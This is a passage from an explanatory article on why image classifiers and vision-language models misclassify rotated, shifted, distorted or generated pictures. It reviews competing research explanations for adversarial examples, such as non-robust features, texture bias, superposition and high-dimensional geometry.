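That figure doesn't estimate how often a classifier fails in traffic, because the random poses include a bus balanced on its nose and objects so far away that they take up little of the picture. Most of the errors also weren't confident. Inception-v3's typical confidence was 21% when it was wrong and 41% when it was right. Still, confident errors occurred across the whole range of poses, and the 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels with a confidence above 70%. Kunz (2019), in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*,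 mentions bobsled, punching bag and parachute among the labels for vehicles. In one pair of pictures, the network recognised a fire truck with 99% confidence, then called it a school bus with 98% confidence after it had turned.

Alcorn and colleagues also checked whether the failures came from the computer graphics. They found 150 real photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and posed their 3D models to match. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, such as an overturned vehicle, the network also mislabelled 98.3% of the matching computer-generated pictures. So these errors also occur with real photographs, but this test doesn't measure how often, because the photographs were chosen for being mislabelled.

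The same poses fooled other networks. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the pictures that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. But AlexNet also got about 99.7% of random poses wrong, so its figure is weak evidence that these errors transfer between networks as crafted perturbations do. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different pictures, provides stronger evidence. It correctly found and labelled 81% of the objects in poses that Inception-v3 recognised, but only 24.5% in poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

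### Newer models and unusual angles

Later networks make far fewer errors on unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) cite an error rate of 14.5% on random poses for EfficientNet, a network trained on about 300 million pictures. This is only roughly comparable with the 97% from Alcorn and colleagues, who used different objects and also moved them around the frame.

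For their own test, Ollikka and colleagues used 3D models of 51 objects with no background. Each AI model or person chose between the correct label and a plausible wrong one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
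| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Claude 3 Opus could score below 50% because any answer other than the two labels counted as wrong. The test was also harder than a random sample of poses because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures from those EfficientNet got wrong. The five vision networks averaged 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the rest. Different training data might explain Gemini's lead, but this test can't show whether it does. All of these commercial models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how newer ones perform.

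More training pictures could reduce these errors, but suitable ones are scarce. Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on unusual poses of their 30 objects, which cut its error rate on those objects from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven different 3D models of the same kinds of object, its error rate was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned how those particular objects look from all sides, rather than how objects in general look when they turn.

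Training on rotated photographs doesn't solve this, because a rotated photograph of a car still doesn't show its underside. Ollikka and colleagues report that networks trained this way handle flat rotations well, but not objects that turn in three dimensions. Abbas and Deny considered making the missing pictures from 3D models, but found that no large enough collection of high-quality models existed (*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, 2022).

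### Small turns and one-pixel shifts

Alcorn and colleagues also measured how far an object has to move before the label changes. For each object, they started from 100 poses that Inception-v3 recognised. They then changed one aspect of each pose to 100 random values while keeping the others fixed, and noted the smallest change that caused an error. The table gives medians.

| What changed | Smallest change that caused an error | Share of random changes that caused an error |
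|---|---|---|
| Position, left or right | 2 pixels | 42% |
| Position, up or down | 4.5 pixels | 49% |
| Distance from the camera | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture | 81% |
| Turning left or right | 10.3° | 69% |
| Tipping forwards or backwards | 8.0° | 83% |
| Rolling sideways | 9.2° | 81% |

The 97% error rate is for completely random poses, although Gizmodo reported it as the rate after slight changes in position. The tests of slight changes started from the few poses that the network recognised in the random trial. Many of these were probably already close to a failure, so a bus seen squarely from the front may tolerate larger changes.

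Two pixels is still a surprisingly small distance. Alcorn and colleagues note that other researchers, including Azulay and Weiss and a team led by Engstrom, had observed the same sensitivity when they shifted flat pictures. This seems odd at first because a convolutional network such as Inception-v3 checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns, so if the picture moves by one pixel, the network's responses to those patterns should move with it.

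The problem starts when the network downsamples, keeping fewer positions from one stage to the next to save computation. Suppose a network outputs 8 at an edge and 0 everywhere else, then keeps only every second value in each row.

| | Values in the row | First, third and fifth values |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 8 |
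| Original, blurred first | 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Shifted, blurred first | 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 4 |

The edge disappears in the first row and remains at full strength in the second, so later stages receive different information about two pictures that look the same to a person. Blurring the values first spreads the edge over its neighbours, so some of it always remains, and the total is 4 in both cases. Blurring also removes some fine detail.

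Real networks usually combine nearby values instead of dropping half of them, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. ResNet-50 halves the width of its grid five times, from 224 positions to 7. Apart from effects at the borders, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels make the whole calculation repeat in a new place. Other shifts change the logits a little, which can change the answer when two labels have similar scores.

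### Photographs that nobody altered

Researchers have also collected ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong. The three best-known collections differ in how far their makers went looking for failures.

ImageNet-A is the most selective. Its makers gathered photographs from the web and kept those that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, got only about 2% of them right. The makers did not alter the photographs, but they did search for failures, as in the test with the worst backgrounds.

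For the ObjectNet test set, people photographed household objects at home, following instructions about the room, the camera angle and how to turn the object, so a picture might show a chair on its side in a bathroom. Nobody selected pictures for their ability to fool a network, yet classifiers' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The rooms, angles and poses all varied, so the drop isn't due to viewpoint alone.

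*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht and colleagues, describes the mildest change. The researchers built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same for CIFAR-10 and matched even the finer categories, such as stealth bombers (0.94% of the new pictures and 0.92% of the old ones). Networks were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet pictures. The newest networks kept their lead on the new pictures, which they should have lost if the drop came from developers tuning networks to the old test set over the years. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that this small difference was enough to cause many errors.

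Scores on all three tests have risen a great deal. In 2022, Google researchers reported that CoCa, a large model trained on pictures and text, correctly classified about 90% of the pictures in ImageNet-A, 83% in ObjectNet and 81% in the repeated ImageNet test. Some of these pictures may have been among the billions of web pictures in its training data, which would inflate the scores.

ImageNet-A is no longer hard for the best models, but it is still hard for many smaller ones that developers use. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped to 27.1% on ImageNet-A for a group of widely used classifiers, the largest of which has about 304 million adjustable weights.

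### Small distortions and vision-language models

Vision-language models have general knowledge that might help them recognize slightly damaged pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested this on 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, using 49 kinds of change. Forty-two of these, such as blur, noise and snow, had three strengths, and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, had only one, for a total of 133 settings.

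The researchers asked 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test of what models can see, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist knowledge and reasoning. Nine of the models answered directly, and the other two reasoned at length first. On MMBench, the nine got about 88% right with the original picture and about 41% with no picture, so having the picture added about 47 points. The table shows how many of those points they lost on average.

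| Change to the picture | Loss on MMBench, in points |
|---|---|
| Enlarging it six times | 30.7 |
| Strong elastic warping | 25.3 |
| Turning it upside down | 10.3 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Mirroring it left to right | 6.9 |
| Removing the colour | 3.2 |

Enlarging the picture hurt every model on MMBench more than any other change, lowering scores by 26.3 to 33.9 points. Saxena and colleagues blame the artefacts that appear when a program fills in new pixels between the old ones. But a plain enlargement loses no information, so some of the damage may come from how programs cropped or shrank the picture afterwards. Heavy JPEG compression, which looks much worse to a person, lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point on average.

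Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass by jumbling neighbouring pixels and blurring the result. The InternVL models lost more points at the lowest strength (9.8) than at the highest (7.1). Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that visible damage is a poor guide to difficulty. There may be a simpler explanation, because the strength setting controls only the amount of blur. If the jumbling stays the same, extra blur may smooth it over, leaving the roughest texture at the lowest strength.

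Flipping can also lower a model's score when its answer is correct. If a question asks what is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, but the benchmark is still scored against the old one. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for questions about colour. The flip results are therefore an upper estimate of the errors caused by changing orientation.

Snow did comparatively little harm. On MMBench, it wasn't among the five most damaging changes for any of the nine models at any strength. Mild snow therefore lowered each model's score by at most 2.8 points, though heavy snow could have lowered the weakest model's score by up to 12.7. On MMMU-Pro, mild snow lowered InternVL3.5-14B's score by 1.5 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 1.2, which is only six to eight questions and could be chance. The snow was artificial, as it is in ImageNet-C.

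Longer reasoning didn't help with the worst distortions. On MMBench, enlarging the picture lowered the score of the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B by 30.2 points and that of the version that reasons before answering by 30.8. The benchmark doesn't measure confidence, so its scores don't distinguish confident mistakes from guesses.

### Strange scenes written by a language model

The Goldilocks Zone study (November 2026) looks for failures in between invisible pixel changes and completely different kinds of picture. Sivakumar and colleagues start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and produce a harder picture in five steps:

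1. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, writes ten new captions that add another object, change the dragonfly's appearance or change the setting.
2. A second language model rejects captions that read unnaturally.
3. An image generator, SDXL, makes one picture from each remaining caption.
4. An object detector discards pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly.
5. A ResNet-50 labels the rest, and the program keeps the picture with the highest loss for "dragonfly".

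There are three rounds, and the winning caption from each becomes the starting point for the next. One dragonfly ends up perched on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets, in front of a blurred pond.

The second step uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* words or word pieces, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

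where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th piece after reading the ones before it. The limit was 80, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 80 equally likely words each time. This removes clumsy sentences but not impossible scenes, as the planets show, so "plausible" here means mainly that the caption reads well.

Accuracy fell by about 45% across several collections of pictures. In one comparison on ImageNet classes, four classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after the first round, 49.5% after the second and 24.0% after the third. Including ResNet-50 among the four lowers the average, because it was used to choose the pictures.

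Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether the classifiers are simply bad at generated pictures by using pictures made from the plain, unedited captions. Accuracy stayed within about one point of the score on real photographs or improved, so the problem isn't that the pictures are artificial. The test doesn't rule out that the generator draws the dragonfly less well when it also has to draw planets and a teacup.

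Wrong labels are a more serious worry. Seven people looked at 699 of the generated pictures, and in 79 of them the detector had found the named object but the people saw none. These were about 16% of the pictures that passed the detector. A picture without a dragonfly is likely to give a high loss for "dragonfly", so the fifth step may favour these faulty pictures.

Many pictures also have more than one reasonable label. Adding another object did the most damage of the three kinds of edit, and a hot-air balloon was the addition that most often ranked hardest across the selecting networks. "Balloon" is itself an ImageNet label, so a classifier that gives this answer for a dog beside a balloon is marked wrong even though it names something in the picture.

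The 45% therefore doesn't estimate how often classifiers fail in unusual but realistic scenes. Some of the effect seems real, though. Three models that had no part in choosing the pictures were tested on the hot-air balloon pictures that all the selecting networks had found hardest. Their accuracy was 11.9 points lower than on other versions of the same scenes. This drop is a fairer measure of a shared weakness, although the problem of two correct labels affects it too.

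Sivakumar and colleagues also asked eight vision-language models questions about pictures made in a similar way, and accuracy fell by about 23%. The models came from recent families such as Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and InternVL. Neither this study nor VLM-RobustBench tested a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so their figures don't show how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would do on the same pictures.

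## Why are classifiers so easily pushed to a wrong answer?

Researchers have known how to make adversarial examples since 2013, but they still don't agree on why these examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists six facts that a good explanation should cover. For instance, the perturbations look like noise, they transfer between networks, and training against them lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Several explanations fit some of these facts, but no experiment has yet shown which one is right.

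### Is the arithmetic too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, which lets tiny changes to thousands of pixel values add up. In an exactly linear network, the gradient would point the same way everywhere, so it would be hard to find a more effective attack than a single gradient sign step.

Real networks don't behave linearly. In the transfer benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, a ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every photograph, while a one-step attack with the same maximum perturbation failed on about half. But that maximum is about 18 times the size of the panda perturbation. A curve is closer to a straight line over a short distance, so the linear approximation may hold better for the faintest perturbations.

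Designs that are far from linear should also resist attack. The radial basis function network had low confidence in its mistakes, which fits this prediction, but it still mislabelled more than half of the altered digits.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) disputed the argument about the number of pixels. Doubling the width and height of a digit by copying each pixel value into four lets a perturbation with the same budget change four times as many values. But the digit also contributes four times as much to the score, so the perturbation is no stronger relative to the digit. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits, a linear classifier didn't become more vulnerable. They also constructed simple sets of pictures that a linear classifier can separate without being vulnerable at all.

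Linearity therefore lets small changes add up, but whether they outweigh the evidence from the object depends on the weights the network has learned. Tanay and Griffin suggested that a classifier becomes easy to fool when its decision boundary tilts in a direction in which the training pictures hardly vary. The training pictures do little to correct the tilt, and a small change to a picture in that direction moves it across the boundary.

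### Training on labels that look wrong

Perhaps the network has learned something true about the pictures that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any calculation *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

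$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change to the image. One example might be a faint pattern in the fine detail of cat photographs that predicts "cat" well. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it gives a network no reason to ignore such a pattern.

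To test the idea, the researchers trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a new label and used projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that made the network give that label.
3. They stored the altered picture with the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
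4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on ordinary pictures with the ordinary labels.

In one version, they chose the new labels at random, so the visible animal gave no information about the label. In the other, they gave every class the next label on the list, so all the dogs were labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible dogs in that version would call every real dog a frog and score close to 0% on the ordinary test. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

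| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| None (guessing) | 10% | 11% |

Only the perturbation connected the new labels to real cats and frogs, so it must have contained information that also helps classify unaltered photographs. This is evidence against the idea that perturbations exploit meaningless glitches.

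The explanation also accounts for why a perturbation made for one network can fool another, since two networks trained on similar pictures can pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from pictures perturbed for a ResNet-50 were also fooled most often by perturbations made for a ResNet-50.

Some of the accuracy may come from robust features. In a published discussion of the paper in 2019, Goh tested how much a simple classifier could learn from the altered pictures using only those features. It did better than guessing with random labels, because a perturbation towards "cat" adds a little visible evidence of a cat, but no better than guessing with next-class labels. The 43.7% accuracy with next-class labels is therefore cleaner evidence than the 63.3% with random labels.

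In the same discussion, Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others. A new network trained on pictures altered this way learned almost nothing about real ones. So at least some adversarial examples result only from faults in a single network. The experiment with wrong labels can't show what share of them do.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested the non-robust features with training methods that don't use labels, such as having a network fill in hidden parts of pictures. The features had worked well for training with labels but were of little use here, while robust features and ordinary photographs remained useful. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training. The original result still stands, because the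 perturbations did teach new networks to label real photographs. But the patterns may depend as much on how label-trained networks process pictures as on the pictures themselves.

### Texture and shape

Classifiers also use visible detail differently from people. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Geirhos and colleagues, proposed the "texture hypothesis" that convolutional networks rely more on surface texture than on an object's overall shape. The researchers used a program to repaint one picture in the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%.

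Classifiers may rely on texture partly because far more pixels show an object's surface than its edge. A network's first layers also detect small local details, and texture is "shape at a fine scale", as the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes it in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*.

Earlier evidence on whether networks rely on shape was mixed. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape and predict people's judgements of shape well. But *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested the network VGG-19 on the outlines of 40 objects, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network ranked the label for the shape first only five times, and 209th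 on average. It relied on shape more for manufactured objects than for animals, so a single figure for "texture bias" leaves out a good deal of variation.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainted pictures made networks look more dependent on texture than they are. The repainting carried over colours and bits of outline along with the texture. It also covered the background, so the texture took up much more of the picture than the shape did. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

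Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 800 pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

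The 28% is hard to explain with a simple texture hypothesis, because each piece was about 37 pixels wide and kept its texture. But shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may confuse a network for other reasons. The 80% is weaker evidence because, by the researchers' own measures, a similar setting of the filter removed only about half of the texture, so a network that depended on texture could still have done fairly well.

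Researchers also disagree about whether the fault lies in the design of the networks. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the preference for texture is built into convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it. In Burgert and colleagues' test, however, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 grid, compared with 28% for the same design trained in the basic way. Training clearly makes a large difference to the use of local shape, though Kayyam could still be right about the shape of the whole object.

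Part of the dispute comes from testing whether a network relies more on shape or texture, when it could be good or bad at using both. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five leading networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People asked to name the shape were right 87% of the time, and people asked to name the texture were right 56% of the time. The people were told which cue to name, while the networks had to give a single answer, but even the networks' combined 62% is below the people's score on shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) instead measures shape recognition without setting it against texture. It uses pairs of pictures that contain the same local pieces, arranged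 to show different objects, and counts a network as correct only if it recognises both.

In the broadest comparison so far, published in the journal *iScience*, Kato, He and colleagues tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to the Swiss newspaper report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), the researchers showed black silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions. When only the silhouette identified the object, the networks consistently did worse than people.

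Reliance on fine detail could help explain why blur and snow cause so many errors. It explains much less about the panda, whose texture looked unchanged. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier findings that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network handles new kinds of pictures. Training on repainted pictures can make a network more robust, but the preference for shape may not be the reason.

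### More features than dimensions

Another explanation is that a network may not have enough space to keep its features separate. After each layer, a network represents the picture as a list of numbers. Researchers often treat a feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of all such lists. A list of 512 numbers allows only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need thousands of features. It can fit them in by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

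Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers. Overlap means that the network can't read one feature without picking up some of the others. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and direction *v*ᵢ, with every direction of length 1, the reading for feature *j* is

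$$\text{reading}_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is 0 for directions at right angles and grows in size as they overlap more. The sum of these products is the interference, which usually stays small on ordinary pictures because each one contains few of the features. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up in the same direction.

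Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose a network has to fit evidence for five labels into two numbers, and spaces the five directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart, in the order of the table. Neighbouring directions then have a product of 0.31, and directions further apart have a product of −0.81. (Husky and panda are neighbours too, since the order runs round the circle.)

| | Panda | Gibbon | School bus | Teapot | Husky |
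|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reading before | **0.46** | 0.32 | −0.26 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Evidence after | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Reading after | 0.38 | **0.40** | −0.14 | −0.49 | −0.16 |

The attacker has added 0.07 to the evidence for a school bus and subtracted 0.07 from the evidence for a husky. The evidence for a panda and a gibbon hasn't changed, and the panda still has the most. But the school bus direction overlaps with the gibbon's and points away from the panda's, so the extra bus evidence raises the gibbon reading by 0.02 and lowers the panda reading by 0.06. Removing husky evidence has a similar effect, and the answer switches to "gibbon". If the network had five numbers and its directions were at right angles, the readings would equal the evidence, and the answer would still be "panda" after the same changes.

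This would also explain why perturbations look meaningless. The attacker changes many features whose only connection to either label is that they share space with it.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one group per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. The researchers can recompute the correct answer after every perturbation, so they don't have to rely on anyone's judgement. They trained small networks that compress the evidence for 6, 30 or 90 classes into a third as many numbers.

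They derived the most damaging perturbation from the arrangement of the directions. To push the answer from class *j* to class *k*, it is proportional to

$$W^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where *W* is the table of weights that compresses the input, and *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity to the formula, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.92 to 0.97.

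That match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the network in this task is linear and the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two logits. A gradient-based attack should find roughly this direction in any linear network, with or without superposition. The transfer result is better evidence. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as separately trained networks arranged their features more similarly. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, mostly after inserting a narrow layer that forces classes to share space.

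Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in small networks and measured their robustness. The networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and are trained to reconstruct all 100. When each feature is rarely present, a network can pack in more of them because they seldom interfere. They trained 30 networks, from one whose features were always present to one whose features were present 10% of the time, and attacked each with perturbations one tenth the length of a typical input. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped clearly once, where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the pattern of overlap matters as well as the amount.

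They then reversed the experiment by training networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and used less superposition. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest.

Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could only compare ResNet-18s of different robustness and look for differences in superposition. They used versions that other researchers had trained against perturbations of different sizes, and for each one they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the first one's internal numbers from a few active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, as expected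 if those versions have less superposition. But robust training might also make a network discard fine detail, which would leave simpler numbers that are easier to reconstruct. So the experiment doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary ResNet-18 vulnerable.

Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition, in which a network packs features together, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient to cause them but not necessary, and the evidence supports this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. It computes a single score from 784 pixel values, so it doesn't need to pack features together, yet crafted perturbations fooled it almost every time.

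### Errors are never far away in many dimensions

A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value, and distances there behave differently from distances in a room. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial high-dimensional task in which every input lies on the surface of a sphere, and proved that even a classifier with a very low error rate must have errors close to most inputs.

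Suppose a classifier is wrong only on a round cap covering 1% of a sphere with radius 1. In three dimensions, a point halfway between the cap's center and the opposite side of the sphere is about 1.27 from the nearest error. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to such halfway points, so the cap must extend almost to them to cover 1%, and the distance shrinks to about 0.10. Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

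Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured real networks. For each class, they looked at the set of all possible pictures that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold. For "cat", this set contains photographs of cats, but also an enormous number of pictures that look like noise.

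Nobody can list such a set, so the researchers drew samples from it. They started from random noise, followed the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat", and stopped when the confidence passed 90%. They repeated this many times and measured in how many independent directions the samples spread out. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

$$d = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

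where *D* is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the rest, *d* is 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, *d* is 100 divided by 82, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the sets had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The 500 is a lower limit because this method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an impossibly large number of samples.

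A gap like this implies a vast difference in the number of pictures. With ten positions along each dimension, 20 dimensions give 10²⁰ combinations and 3,060 dimensions give 10³⁰⁶⁰. Salvatore and colleagues call this "exponential misalignment" between networks and people.

Larger pictures gave the same result. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the effective dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP, a picture had to reach a match score of 0.6, about twice what real photographs usually get for a simple description. The sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters each still had more than 135,000 dimensions.

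If the set for "cat" fills nearly the whole space, any picture of a dog should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, with *d* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to its surface is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where *R* is a kind of average radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring, and each of those *D* − *d* directions adds one such difference. The second term matters only if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the picture in the remaining directions. With *D* = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional set and only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one.

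In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Even 50 is much more than the standard attack budget of 8/255 allows, which is a squared length of about 3. The formula shows why distance should fall as dimension rises, but it doesn't by itself explain how such small changes can produce a wrong label.

### Eighteen networks and the limits of a correlation

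Salvatore and colleagues tested the prediction on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions. Random noise was also further from their sets, with an average squared distance of about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. None of the networks had been trained to have low-dimensional sets.

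The most robust networks still had an effective dimension of about 250, far above that of real photographs. Most of their samples looked like noise, but a few were recognisable. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" looked like those animals, and these classes had effective dimensions of 140, 133 and 80.

Dimension doesn't fall steadily as robustness rises, though. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had effective dimensions from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples were unrecognisable. Its set for "frog" was nearly as high-dimensional as an ordinary network's.

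The correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Most of the robust networks became robust through training on perturbed pictures, which could shrink the sets and improve robustness separately. The 90% threshold may also affect the correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident when they label a test picture correctly, whereas ordinary ones are often at least 95% confident. The threshold therefore selects unusually confident answers from a robust network but typical ones from an ordinary network, so the two sets aren't quite comparable.

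The way the researchers drew their samples raises a further doubt. Each sample starts as random noise, which already spreads across almost all 3,072 directions. If a short step is enough to turn noise into a confident "cat", the finished samples are still mostly noise and have nearly the same spread. The high dimension and the short distance may then partly reflect the same fact, which is that inputs the network confidently labels "cat" lie close to almost any input. This fact is important, but it describes the vulnerability more than it explains it.

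The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 comes from photographs, while the network's figure comes from every picture it would accept. People would accept many pictures that no camera has taken, such as a cat photograph with faint noise on it. The set of pictures people would accept is therefore larger than the set of photographs, though surely far smaller than a set consisting mostly of noise.

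### What would tell the explanations apart?

Most of these explanations can be true together. A network could learn fragile patterns from its training pictures and store them in overlapping directions. Near-linear arithmetic would then let small changes add up, and the network would confidently misclassify some slightly altered version of every picture. Gorton and Lewis account for the wrong-label experiment this way. They think the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, so a new network can learn something real from them.

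Researchers could test these explanations against each other by giving a network more room for the same features and keeping everything else fixed. If superposition is the main cause, the network should become harder to fool, provided it uses the extra room to separate the features. If fragile patterns in the pictures are the main cause, the extra room should help little, because those patterns would still predict the labels.

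The wrong-label experiment could also separate these two explanations. Researchers could craft the perturbations on one network, then use the perturbed pictures to train a second network forced to arrange its features differently. If the second network still learned to recognise real cats and frogs, the useful information must be in the pictures. If it learned only when the two networks arranged their features the same way, the perturbations would mostly reflect how the first network packs its features.

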